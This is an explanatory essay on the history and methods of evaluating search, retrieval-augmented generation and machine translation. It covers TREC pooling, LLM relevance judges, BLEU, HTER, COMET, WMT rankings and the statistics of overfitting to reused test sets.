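Recall and average precision both depend on R, but assessors read only the pool, so they cannot know the true R. NIST treats every unjudged document as irrelevant. Suppose the document at rank 2 in the example above was also relevant but no assessor had read it. The true score would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75, not 0.56.

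A group that contributed to the pool faces little of this risk, because assessors read its top documents. The risk is greater for a later system that finds relevant documents nobody had retrieved before, and researchers reuse TREC's collections for years. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026), NIST's overview of the 2025 round, describes how Zobel tested for this in 1998. Zobel took each run that had contributed to a pool, removed from the answer key the relevant documents that only that run had found, and scored it again as if it had not contributed. On the 1996 collection, those documents had raised a run's score by 0.5 percent on average and 3.5 percent at most. On the 1994 collection, the average was 2.2 percent.

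So the early pools did miss relevant documents, as Harman also found, but the omissions affected all runs about equally. Zobel's test gives less assurance that a system unlike any in the pool would be scored fairly, because the test removes one run but keeps every document that similar runs found.

The assessors' judgments are another weak point, because people disagree about relevance and the same person may decide differently on another day. Voorhees tested how much this mattered by scoring the same systems with different answer keys. One key counted a document as relevant if any assessor had accepted it, and another only if all of them had. The scores changed, but the systems stayed in much the same order, because a lenient or strict assessor tends to raise or lower all the systems' scores together.

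Both experiments support TREC's rankings more than its scores. A buyer can learn little from an average precision of 0.3 about how much a system would miss in an office, but a consistent lead over a rival on the same topics probably reflects a real difference between the systems.

Even the rankings can fail if a collection is too large for its pools. In 2005 two TREC tasks used a collection so large that one common type of document crowded the others out of the pools. Systems that were good at finding the rarer type then lost points for returning documents no assessor had read. Soboroff and Awad consider such an evaluation invalid. The pools were too shallow for the size of the collection, and no fixed number of judgements guarantees that a collection will avoid this problem. NIST has since tried several other ways of choosing what to judge, including algorithms that pick the next document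 based on the judgements so far. These methods need fewer judgements, but they can favour the systems that took part, complicate the logistics, or both.

### New tasks and sister programmes

TREC began adding specialised tasks, called tracks, in 1994, and had dropped general ad hoc search by 2000. Outside researchers propose most tracks, and a committee chooses among the proposals. In a track's first year, the organisers often mainly learn what the problem is.

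Each new task needed its own data, and often its own measure. In the question answering track, which began in 1999, systems had to return an answer instead of a document. In 2007, for example, they had to name the founder of the fashion house Chanel and women who had worn its clothes to award ceremonies. When a question had one right answer, organisers scored each system by the reciprocal of the rank it gave that answer, so a right answer in third place earned a third of a point.

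TREC's method was hard to apply to web search because the web has no fixed size, which makes recall impossible to calculate. The organisers instead used increasingly large samples of web pages.

The legal track, begun in 2006, dealt with lawsuits in which each side must hand over the relevant documents from its files. Lawyers need very high recall, they pay to review every irrelevant document a search returns, and they care more about the case at hand than average performance. Paul Grimm, a US magistrate judge, wrote in one ruling that the track could be expected to identify sound search methods, and that following them would support a party's claim to have searched reasonably.

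Getting the data was sometimes the hardest part of a track. Organisers of the video track mailed hard drives to participants. Privacy law prevented universities from sharing their email for the spam track, so the organisers used messages made public during the investigation of the energy company Enron. Other tracks have covered genomics, medical records, misinformation and fair ranking.

Several tracks became programmes of their own. The video track left in 2003 to become TRECVID, which NIST has now merged back into TREC. A track on searching in one language for documents in another led to CLEF, a European series, in 2000. Japan's NTCIR, which concentrates on East Asian languages and English, first met in 1999. *NTCIR-19 2nd Call for Participation* (Ruiz-Dolz, 2026) lists 14 tasks for the current round. India's FIRE (2026) has run similar shared tasks since 2008.

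The number of groups taking part in TREC peaked at 121 in 2011 and fell to 46 in 2023. It has since recovered to 73, as TREC began testing a new kind of system.

### Scoring generated answers

That new system uses retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches a collection and passes what it finds to a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, which writes an answer with citations. The track on RAG for web search drew 23 groups in 2025, the most of TREC's ten tracks. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) describe a related track that asked for reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian.

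Assessors can't grade a paragraph written by a system against a list of relevant documents, so they grade it against "nuggets", which are facts a good answer should include or questions it should answer. To make the nuggets, they judge source passages in the usual way, write a short sentence for each relevant one, and refine these sentences. Each sentence of a system's answer must cite a document, and the assessor looks for nuggets in the sentence only after checking that the document is relevant and supports it. Precision and recall can then apply to nuggets much as they did to documents.

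This catches some of the false statements that language models invent, because the cited document won't support them. But assessors do not check whether a sentence is true, so a sentence that repeats an error in its source can pass, and a true one with a bad citation fails. The score also does not measure presentation. Soboroff and Awad point out that an answer would currently score the same if its sentences were in random order.

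They also describe a more serious loss. For decades, outsiders could test new search systems on old TREC collections without paying for new judgements, because assessors had already judged most of the documents those systems returned. These evaluations don't offer anything equivalent, because somebody has to judge the new sentences each RAG system writes.

### Can a language model be the judge?

Human judgements for a large campaign such as TREC can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Farzi, Hagen and colleagues' *Auto-Judge* (2026). NIST says in its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) that it cannot predict so far ahead what resources it will have for manual assessment. An obvious remedy is to let a language model do the judging.

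Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) compared NIST's usual manual judging on the 2024 RAG track with three alternatives that used a language model, one of them fully automatic. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, and so runs from −1 to 1. The fully automatic and manual rankings had a tau of 0.89, which means they disagreed on roughly one pair in eighteen. The researchers concluded that automatic judgements could replace manual ones for comparing systems, and that adding human help brought no obvious benefit.

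Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected that conclusion. They noted that easy comparisons between good and terrible systems inflate the overall figure. Among the best 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Their objection is fair, since researchers usually want to know whether a new method beats the best existing ones, but it isn't decisive. The leading systems had similar scores and people had judged only 27 topics, so chance could account for some of the differences, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge.

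Their better evidence is a run that Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo entered to exploit the automatic judge. The team collected the top documents from 15 ordinary runs, had a language model grade them using a published judging prompt, and submitted them in the model's order of preference. The run came 5th under the automatic judge and 28th under human assessors.

This can happen without cheating. Clarke and Dietz took the 2024 runs and re-sorted each one by the automatic judge's own grades, as any developer might. Human assessors' scores for the runs generally improved, so the grades helped with search, but they were no longer any use for scoring the systems. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the automatic measure, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 when people judged them. Among the top five, tau fell to −0.40, so the automatic and human rankings disagreed more often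 than they agreed.

Ian Soboroff, one of TREC's organisers at NIST, co-authored the Upadhyay paper, but *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) argues against using models this way. If a model writes the answer key, the test cannot measure performance beyond that model's own. A search system that recognised relevance better than the model would lose points wherever the two differed, which matters more as search systems improve.

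Some researchers are trying to combine human and model judgements. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025) use a model's predictions to guide which documents people judge, then use the human judgements to correct the model's remaining predictions. They report better results than existing methods at almost any budget. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) similarly aims to use models where their confidence is high and people for the rest.

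For 2026, NIST added a track called AutoJudge, in which entrants submit automatic judges instead of search systems. Each judge scores the answers that other tracks have collected. It does this before the human assessments exist, so no model can have memorised them. The organisers then check how closely each judge's ranking matches the human one.

Farzi and colleagues tested judges built on two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on data from 2025, with mixed results. On the RAG track, the judges had tau values of about 0.5, against 0.26 for a simple formula based on matching words and answer length. On a track about assessing whether news is trustworthy, the formula did better than either model, at 0.53 against 0.40 and 0.43. Both models date from 2024, so the trial is weak evidence of how the best current models would do. On the multilingual news reports, Llama agreed with the official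 scores more closely than Qwen did, but those scores came from a program that ran on a newer version of Llama.

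## How was machine translation scored, and what did automatic scoring change?

A speech recogniser's output has one correct transcript to match, and a TREC assessor can answer yes or no for each document, but a translation can't be scored in either way. "The committee turned down the plan" and "The panel rejected the proposal" could both be correct translations of the same French sentence, but they share only the word "the". A scorer who counts differences from one good translation will therefore mark down other good ones.

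The ALPAC committee complained in 1966 that nobody could measure translation quality reliably, and DARPA still had this problem when it resumed funding translation in 1991. John White of PRC, the contractor that ran DARPA's translation tests, told a workshop that the usual criterion seemed to be "Is this okay or not?" (White 1992, *The DARPA Methodology*).

### DARPA's tests, 1992 to 1994

DARPA was funding three very different systems. IBM's Candide translated French using statistics from a large body of existing translations. It estimated which English words were likely to correspond to which French ones, and which English words were likely to follow one another. Pangloss, a joint project of Carnegie Mellon and two other universities, translated Spanish using linguistic rules and stored knowledge, and relied on a person to resolve ambiguous passages. Lingstat, from the speech company Dragon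 Systems, combined statistics with linguistic analysis and gave cues to an English speaker, who wrote the translation from Japanese.

White's team wanted all three systems to translate the same texts so that they could be compared. Professional translators translated *Wall Street Journal* articles about mergers into French, Spanish and Japanese, and the systems translated them back into English. People who had never studied those languages then answered multiple-choice questions about the systems' output. These readers made about one error per passage even on the original English. Separately, professional translators graded the output on the government's scale for human translators.

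The organisers kept neither method in that form. When a reader misunderstood a back-translated article, nobody could tell whether the machine or the professional translator had introduced the mistake. The grading panel needed scarce experts for a week or more, and the experts struggled to agree. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that the machines also made so many errors that the organisers had to change the grading limits.

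In the later rounds, English speakers with no special knowledge of the source language judged the output on adequacy, fluency and informativeness, which *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation* (White and Taylor, 1998) defines. Adequacy is how much of the information in a professional translation the output contains. Raters compared the two in fragments, usually shorter than a sentence. Fluency is how well the output reads as ordinary English, and raters judged it sentence by sentence without looking at the professional version. Informativeness is whether readers can find specific facts in the output, which the organisers measured with six multiple-choice questions per passage. Raters marked adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5, and the organisers rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1, so a 3 became 0.5.

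In January 1994, nine developers whose systems were already in regular use joined the test with 13 entries. The table compares each DARPA system with a strong rival from that group.

| System | Source language | Adequacy | Fluency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide (DARPA) | French | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| XLT | French | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Pangloss (DARPA) | Spanish | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
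| SPANAM | Spanish | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Lingstat (DARPA) | Japanese | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| NEC Pivot | Japanese | 0.22 | 0.21 | below 0.51 |

In the 1994 translation tests, the established systems won eight of the nine comparisons. SPANAM, the Pan American Health Organization's system, beat Pangloss by a wide margin on every measure. Candide came close to the best French system on fluency but was well behind on adequacy, as one might expect of a program that had a good statistical model of English but no other information about what a text meant. Statistical methods therefore had far less success in these tests than SPHINX had had in speech recognition.

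Lingstat's one win, the highest informativeness score for Japanese, is doubtful. It also had the lowest scores for adequacy and fluency, and informativeness was the worst of the three measures at distinguishing systems. White and colleagues checked this by dividing the variance between systems by the average variance within them. The ratio was 7.5 for fluency, 4.9 for adequacy and 0.76 for informativeness.

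Thirty people each spent a day scoring the January round, making 769 judgements on average. The analysis showed that the rater, the text, its subject and its place in the booklet had all affected the marks. For the August round, the organisers raised the number of texts from 20 to 100 per language and collected five times as many judgements per system. They also dropped translations made with human help, because those scores had mostly reflected the helper's skill and the quality of the screen layout.

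White and Taylor accepted that the results were meaningful but thought the tests were expensive. The expense also limited what the tests could be used for, because a developer who changed one rule couldn't assemble thirty raters the next day to find out whether it had helped.

White and Taylor's own remedy was to ask what a translation was good enough for. In one Japanese sample, a statement that 70 percent of a class was Japanese came out as "the inside seven tenths was the Japanese person". Text that bad might still help an analyst discard irrelevant documents. Picking out names and dates needs better output, and publication needs the best. White and Taylor hoped to find a short set of test sentences that would predict which of these jobs a system could support. A buyer would have learned more from such a test than from an adequacy score of 0.64. Researchers instead adopted a score that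 a computer could calculate.

### How BLEU works

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), a method for scoring machine translation automatically. DARPA paid for part of the work. People must first translate the test texts at least once, preferably several times, to provide references. A program can then score any number of systems in seconds.

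BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in a reference. A sequence of n words is an n-gram, so "the red car" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. For each length from one to four words, the program calculates a precision:

p_n = output n-grams that match a reference / all n-grams in the output

A simple count would be easy to exploit. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat", an output of "the" written seven times would have perfect 1-gram precision, because every word occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so a sequence can match only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision falls to 2/7.

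Precision also rewards very short outputs, as it does very short lists of search results. Recall is the usual guard, but it makes little sense with several references, since no good translation contains all the alternative wordings at once. The IBM team used a brevity penalty, BP, instead. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference,

BP = 1 if c is greater than r, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

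The final score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × exp((log p1 + log p2 + log p3 + log p4) / 4)

Suppose the precisions are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the output has 18 words and the reference has 20. The product of the precisions is 0.0576, and its fourth root is 0.49. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 20/18), or 0.895. The BLEU score is therefore 0.49 × 0.895 = 0.44.

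Because the formula multiplies the precisions, one zero makes the whole score zero. A decent sentence can easily have no four-word matches, so researchers pool the counts over hundreds of sentences before calculating the score.

The IBM team compared BLEU with human ratings of five sets of translations from Chinese, three by machines and two by people. The correlation was 0.99 with raters who knew only English and 0.96 with raters who knew both languages. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only five points and the human translators were far ahead of the machines. Clarke and Dietz later objected to this sort of easy comparison in search.

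BLEU nonetheless changed how people built translation systems, because developers could score a new version every night. In 2003 Franz Och, then at the University of Southern California, had a program adjust a system's weights until its BLEU score on a practice set stopped rising. The system was then being optimised for the same score used to measure its progress.

### NIST's open tests and GALE

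DARPA asked NIST to build a scoring service based on IBM's idea. *Benchmark Tests* (2007), NIST's list of its evaluations, dates the agency's translation tests from 2001. George Doddington devised a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer word sequences. He checked this kind of scoring against the human ratings that DARPA had paid for in 1994, so those expensive ratings helped to justify the cheaper automatic method.

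The NIST tests mainly covered news in Arabic and Chinese, and groups without DARPA money could enter. Och had moved to Google and had helped build the statistical system it entered in 2005. That system led both main contests. On Arabic it had a BLEU score of 0.51, against 0.47 for the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and 0.46 for IBM. On Chinese it scored 0.35, against 0.31 for the runner-up. Systran's commercial rule-based system scored 0.11 on Arabic. Google's public translation service still used Systran's software at the time, but Google replaced it with its own over the next two years.

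DARPA's next programme, Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE), put much more pressure on its contractors. It paid large teams, led by IBM, BBN and SRI, to turn Arabic and Chinese text and broadcasts into usable English. Teams could lose their funding if they missed accuracy targets, which rose each year from 75 percent for text and 65 percent for speech in the first phase towards a final goal of about 95 percent.

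With contracts at stake, DARPA did not rely on BLEU. GALE used an error score called the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. An editor takes the machine's output and, with a professional translation as a guide, makes as few changes as possible until the text is understandable English with the right meaning. The score is

HTER = edits made / words in the reference translation

An edit is an inserted, deleted or replaced word, or a phrase moved to another place. Three edits against a 20-word reference give an error rate of 15 percent, which GALE counted as 85 percent accuracy. Editors leave unexpected but correct wording alone, so it does not raise the error rate. This solves the problem that a sentence can have many correct translations, but it requires human labour again, so the teams kept using automatic scores for daily development and human editors were used only for the official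 test.

### The case against BLEU

In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn of the University of Edinburgh published the best-known criticism of BLEU, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. The entry that human raters liked best on NIST's 2005 Arabic test came only sixth on BLEU. It was unusual because English speakers had edited a machine's output to produce it. BLEU's agreement with the human ratings was very poor with that entry included but good without it.

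In their second case, which involved ordinary software, human raters preferred Systran's translations from French to those of statistical systems, but BLEU scored Systran no better. Statistical systems learn from the same sort of text as the references, so they tend to pick the same words, while a rule-based system such as Systran may choose a good synonym and get no credit. Some of Google's 0.40 lead over Systran in 2005 may therefore have come from the scoring, but the lead is too large for scoring to explain all of it.

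They also made a mathematical argument. In the worked example above, about 10 of the output's 17 word pairs match the reference. Keeping the matching pairs together divides the 18 words into 8 blocks, which can be arranged in 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 ways. Every arrangement would keep all the matches and so score at least as well as the original, but most would be gibberish.

BLEU's defenders could reply that no real system shuffles its words at random, and that errors on single sentences largely cancel out over a whole test. The critics accepted BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same kind. Most researchers were doing that in 2006, when nearly every new system was statistical. The defence weakened in the mid-2010s, when neural networks replaced statistical systems and people again had to compare different kinds of system.

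By then the main yearly contest was WMT, which began in 2006 as a workshop on statistical translation and became a conference in 2016. It has also tested automatic scores since 2008, according to *Remedy* (2025), a paper on a newer scoring method. The organisers collect human ratings and check which automatic scores agree with them. In 2022 they put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their report.

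The replacements were learned metrics. COMET, first published in 2020, is a neural network that takes the source text, the machine translation and a reference translation as input, and predicts the score a human rater would give the machine translation. Its developers trained it on ratings from earlier WMT rounds. Because it compares meanings more than exact words, it can give a good paraphrase a high score.

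Human rating also had to improve. WMT had relied heavily on crowd workers, who gave each translation an overall score out of 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) instead had professional translators annotate output from ten of the best entries of 2020, including human translations, using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They marked each error and recorded its type and severity. The study found that some automatic metrics could outperform the crowd workers. It also cited arguments that careless human evaluation had led to false claims that machines had matched human translators.

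### Do the replacements work better?

In 2025 WMT's organisers published an automatic ranking before the human results and warned, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), that it might favour certain entrants. Some systems produce many candidate translations and use a learned metric to choose among them, which raises their scores on related metrics even when the translations are no better. Shy-hunyuan-MT, from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in that ranking for all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters placed it considerably below the leaders.

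Learned metrics may also no longer work for comparing the best systems. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took about 400 English texts from the 2025 round, sampled eight translations of each into Chinese or Russian, and compared various rankings of them with the human ranking. The best learned metric had a Kendall's tau of 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. Large language models that compared the translations two at a time did better, with tau values of up to 0.23 and 0.31, but the agreement was still weak. For Chinese, the best of these models picked the translation that humans had scored highest about one time in five, compared with one in eight by chance.

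BLEU looks less obsolete for ranking whole systems than for judging individual passages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, reprints results from WMT's 2026 test of automatic scores. On agreement with human raters about which systems are better, where the maximum is 1, the leading language-model judges scored 0.92, a multilingual version of BLEU 0.885 and a 2022 version of COMET 0.86. On individual passages, the best judges reached about 0.74, compared with 0.61 for COMET and 0.57 for BLEU.

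The human ratings behind all these comparisons are noisy. In Tencent's own trial, ten annotators who had English degrees or were studying for them each gave the same 651 translations a mark out of 100. The standard deviation of the marks for a single translation averaged almost 16 points. The rating method also affects the results. In one comparison of eight systems, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that WMT's ratings could not reliably separate seven of them, while a more detailed procedure sorted the same eight into seven distinct levels. Different procedures also ranked the systems in different orders.

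### Who leads now, and who runs the test

The 2025 round compared 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected translations from 24 language models and online services. To avoid contamination, the organisers chose recent texts, such as opinion articles from February 2025. For several categories of text, they used a program to pick the passages likely to be hardest to translate. Professional annotators rated the output for about half of the 30 language pairs. In most cases they used Error Span Annotation, a method similar to MQM but less expensive, in which they marked the faulty parts of each translation and then gave it an overall score.

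Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, beating the other models in 14 language pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a set of slides by one of the organisers, reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task. The human reference translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs, compared with 7 of 11 the year before in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), though the set of languages was different. A reference is a single commissioned translation, so beating it is easier than beating a good translator with time to spare. The systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

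The organisers changed the rules for 2026 because of problems with automatic scores. WMT (2026) announced that people would rate every entry except obvious failures by comparing translations with one another, and that there would be no preliminary automatic ranking. Systems also had to follow instructions, such as using a given glossary or a formal tone.

Automatic judges give a rough idea of how the 2026 systems compare. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that ranked Wayfinder, Lumen and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 near the top and small open models at the bottom. Lumen is a fairly small system from Alibaba. Its developers also used a language model as judge because the human results were not yet out, according to *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026).

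Tencent later ran newer models on most of the 2026 test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led with 92.6 out of 100, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 91.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 89.5. Microsoft's older translation service scored 66.5. The judges were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and an older Qwen model, so the top two places look suspicious. An OpenAI model, as an alternative judge, also put the DeepSeek and Qwen systems ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, but by less than two points. The large gap between these models and Microsoft's service is much more reliable than the order at the top.

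No US agency appears among the organisers or sponsors of the current WMT contest. Tom Kocmi of the AI company Cohere is the contact for the 2026 round, and the other organisers have come mostly from European and American universities and from companies including Google and Microsoft. Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Tencent are among the sponsors that paid for test translations and human ratings, and the British government's research funding body gave some support. Several of these companies make systems that the contest ranks, whereas NIST sold no translation systems. WMT guards against bias mainly by publishing its data. For the 2025 round, the organisers released all the submissions, source texts, references and human judgements, so a rival who doubts the ranking can recalculate it.

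## Why would a shared test make research go faster?

People who ran, entered or studied these evaluations have proposed at least six ways a shared test could speed up research. Some would work just as well if a funder provided data and money without ranking anyone, so they need to be separated from the rest before the contests get credit for the progress.

### Paying for data once

A speech recogniser or translation system needs thousands of examples with the correct answers attached. These are expensive to make but almost free to copy. A laboratory that pays for its own has a strong reason to keep them from its rivals, while a funder can pay once and give them to everyone.

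Language data was expensive even for IBM. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the head of IBM's speech group, traces some of DARPA's efforts to Jelinek's attempts in the mid-1980s to save money by sharing dictionaries and translated texts with outsiders. In 1989 IBM gave away the matched English and French records of the Canadian parliament that it used in its translation research. The founders of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which was set up in 1992, thought that a lack of shareable data was holding the field back, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022). The consortium's list of grants includes a single DARPA award of $13.3 million for language data for two programmes, one of them EARS.

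A library could do all this without scoring anyone, which weakens the argument that the tests themselves speed up research. DARPA, for example, could have bought its speech recordings and skipped the tests. TREC is a partial exception because the competitors' runs determine which documents the assessors read, so the contest produces the data.

### Cheap entry

Once the task, the data and the scoring program exist, a newcomer needs only an idea and a computer. More groups then try more things, and the best of fifty attempts is usually better than the best of five. This ease of entry attracted unpaid entrants to DARPA's speech tests, but the clearest example is CIFAR-10, a computer vision dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers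 that report results on it. According to folklore, researchers first found some of the best designs for recognising full-size photographs while working on CIFAR-10.

Even with free data, researchers still have to pay for computing. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) put the annual computing budgets behind the largest language models at hundreds of millions of dollars, far beyond any university laboratory. Having more entrants also makes it more likely that the winner was just lucky. Donoho warns that some contests are close enough for a set of random tweaks to win.

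### Settling arguments

Liberman recalls meeting Kenneth Church in the late 1970s, when Church was an MIT student. Church was writing rules for which speech sounds may follow one another, and Liberman suggested counting real examples and attaching probabilities to the rules. Church replied with a professor's maxim, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." He later became a leading advocate of statistical methods.

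The two sides couldn't settle that disagreement by experiment because they had no agreed way to run one. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a field in which reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the rest, resulting in "content-free debates". In 1988 Church presented a statistical program that labelled each word in a text by part of speech. People had told him beforehand that this problem was solved, along with the rest of syntax. The audience liked the program anyway, because it worked and could stand up to testing.

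A score saves time in such a field because an outsider with an unfashionable method no longer has to win over hostile researchers before anyone will try it. Neural networks may be another example. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) cite colleagues who suggest that researchers were slow to accept these networks because they had no way to check whether the idea was good. Church and Liberman think shared benchmarks helped, but they also credit faster hardware and larger datasets.

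In Church's own task, labeling parts of speech, programs agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, which looks like human-level performance. Yet the programs make some mistakes that no person would make, and the score does not distinguish these from differences of opinion. Church and Hestness say that this problem has held back work on the task for decades. Even so, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best previous result as the main justification for a new algorithm.

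### Publishing the winner's method

DARPA and NIST usually required entrants to explain their methods, so a good idea could reach every competitor before the next round. Many rival groups adopted BM25, the London group's scoring rule for TREC. Voorhees calls this arrangement "coopetition" because cooperating increases the total benefits, even though competing may win one group a larger share.

Donoho writes that in some contests DARPA let entrants keep their code and methods confidential, so the losers did not necessarily learn how the winner had won. The $1 million Netflix contest for predicting film ratings, which ended in 2009, also produced little code sharing. Even when a method was published, researchers who tried to rebuild it from the paper kept running into undocumented steps, and many came to distrust other people's results altogether. Church and Kordoni (2022) argue in *Emerging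 Trends* that when the top score becomes the main prize, chasing it displaces coopetition, or cooperation between competitors.

### Hill-climbing

A developer with an automatic score can change one part of a system, run the test, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat. Researchers call this hill-climbing. Church and Hestness recall that people who had objected to twice-yearly official tests began testing themselves every hour.

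Small gains add up quickly at that pace. If each of a hundred changes removes 1 percent of the remaining errors, 37 percent of the original errors remain (0.99 to the hundredth power). Liberman thinks language technology improved in much this way, through many small steps and no major breakthrough. Voorhees attributes the largest part of the early improvement in search to test collections that allowed "tight research cycles".

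Sometimes a program could do the work of raising the score, as when Franz Och automated the tuning of translation systems on BLEU in 2003. Church and Hestness found this disturbing at first, since a search over many candidate translations might find bad ones that happened to score well. To their surprise, the tuning worked. In 2025, WMT's organisers met a problem closer to the one Church and Hestness had feared, with entrants that used learned metrics to pick their translations.

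The other difficulty is that noise can hide small improvements. If a system gets 20 percent of 10,000 test items wrong, the standard error of that figure is 0.4 percentage points, but a change that removes 1 percent of the errors lowers the error rate by only 0.2 points. Comparing two versions on the same items reduces the noise, but a developer who tries a hundred changes and keeps whatever raises the score will still keep some that raised it only by chance.

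### Keeping the money coming

During the AI boom of Church's student years, researchers would finish a grant, declare its problems solved and ask for money to work on harder ones. Church and Hestness call this a pyramid system, and it ended in a bust. A falling error rate on a shared test gave programme managers better evidence to show their superiors. Liberman says this proof of gradual progress justified stable funding for decades, even though the technology had no "killer app".

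The managers could show progress on the test, but Jack Godfrey, one of the creators of the Switchboard recordings, saw a large gap between how systems did in academic contests and how they did on the sponsors' real tasks. Experts weren't getting more optimistic, either. Church and Liberman cite surveys from 1997 and 2003, and in both, speech researchers put various goals about a decade away.

### Which of these matters most?

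Liberman lists low barriers to entry and a research community with shared goals among the benefits, but calls the proof of progress "perhaps most important". Church accepts most of this account but puts more weight on the end of the old debates. Church also worries more than Liberman that the literature is filling with better numbers and offering less and less insight.

Donoho gives a different explanation. Donoho (2017) called the common task framework the "secret sauce" of research on prediction, but by 2023 Donoho had decided that a contest with a public score was not enough. In Donoho's view, fast progress also needs shared data and shared code that anyone can rerun. All three have to be nearly effortless to use, a combination Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility". Without the data, nobody can repeat the experiment, without the code, each group has to rebuild the winner's work,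 and without the contest, there is no agreed problem to improve on. With all three, a researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, alter it and post a new score, and others can do the same.

Donoho argues that AI could not have advanced so much in a decade without the three practices, and that if deep learning had not come along, some other technique would probably have had the same success. The evidence for this is thin. It is mostly Donoho's impression that fields with only one or two of the practices move more slowly, and two of the examples fit the theory badly. Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, spread quickly through biology because it was easy to use and drew attractive plots. Its success shows how fast a tool can spread, but doesn't show that a scored contest made it better. CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes,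 has by Donoho's own account followed all three practices since the 1990s, but it produced only gradual improvement until DeepMind arrived with enormous computing power.

The reproducibility of machine learning research is also in some doubt. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, compares the field's problems with the replication crisis in psychology and cites arguments that readers can't take some published results at face value.

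Liberman is probably right about the 1980s, when the alternative to a funded programme with tests was very little research. But steady funding explains why there was more research, not why each year of research achieved more. Hill-climbing on shared data is the best candidate explanation for that. It changed how often researchers found out whether they were right, and it works without DARPA's early workshops or Donoho's modern software. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, compares the practice to distributed optimisation, in which many workers search for a solution in parallel, and complains that few people in machine learning seem interested in why it works so well.

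### Why doesn't a reused test wear out?

Hill-climbing ought to ruin a test, because the more often developers consult the same items, the more their systems should fit the quirks of those items rather than the task. Statistical theory makes this worry precise.

Take k systems that their developers have finished before anyone looks at the test, and n test items drawn at random. For one system, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens to at least one of the k systems is at most k times as large. Setting that equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

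ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

So with probability 1 − δ, all k measured error rates are within ε of their true values. With 1,000 systems, 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, ε is 2.3 percentage points. ε grows slowly with the number of systems, because that number is inside a logarithm. It would be 1.4 points for one system and 3.0 points for a million.

However, the systems must be chosen in advance. In hill-climbing, the developer chooses each new system after seeing the previous systems' scores, which contain information about the particular items in the test.

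In an extreme case of this problem, a researcher submits 1,000 sets of coin-flip answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. By luck, about half the sets will score slightly above 50 percent. The researcher reverses every answer in the other sets, so that they also score above 50 percent, and then combines all the sets by majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 60 percent, although the same procedure would get 50 percent on new questions. The error is 10 points, more than four times the formula's limit for 1,000 systems fixed in advance.

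Better scoring methods can delay the damage from reusing a test. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a leaderboard, designed by Avrim Blum and Hardt, that reports a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far. Revealing less allows much better guarantees of accuracy. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) presents a related method for letting analysts consult the same withheld data many times. But in the general case, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient method can keep even mild guarantees for more than about n² questions that depend on earlier answers, where n is the number of withheld examples.

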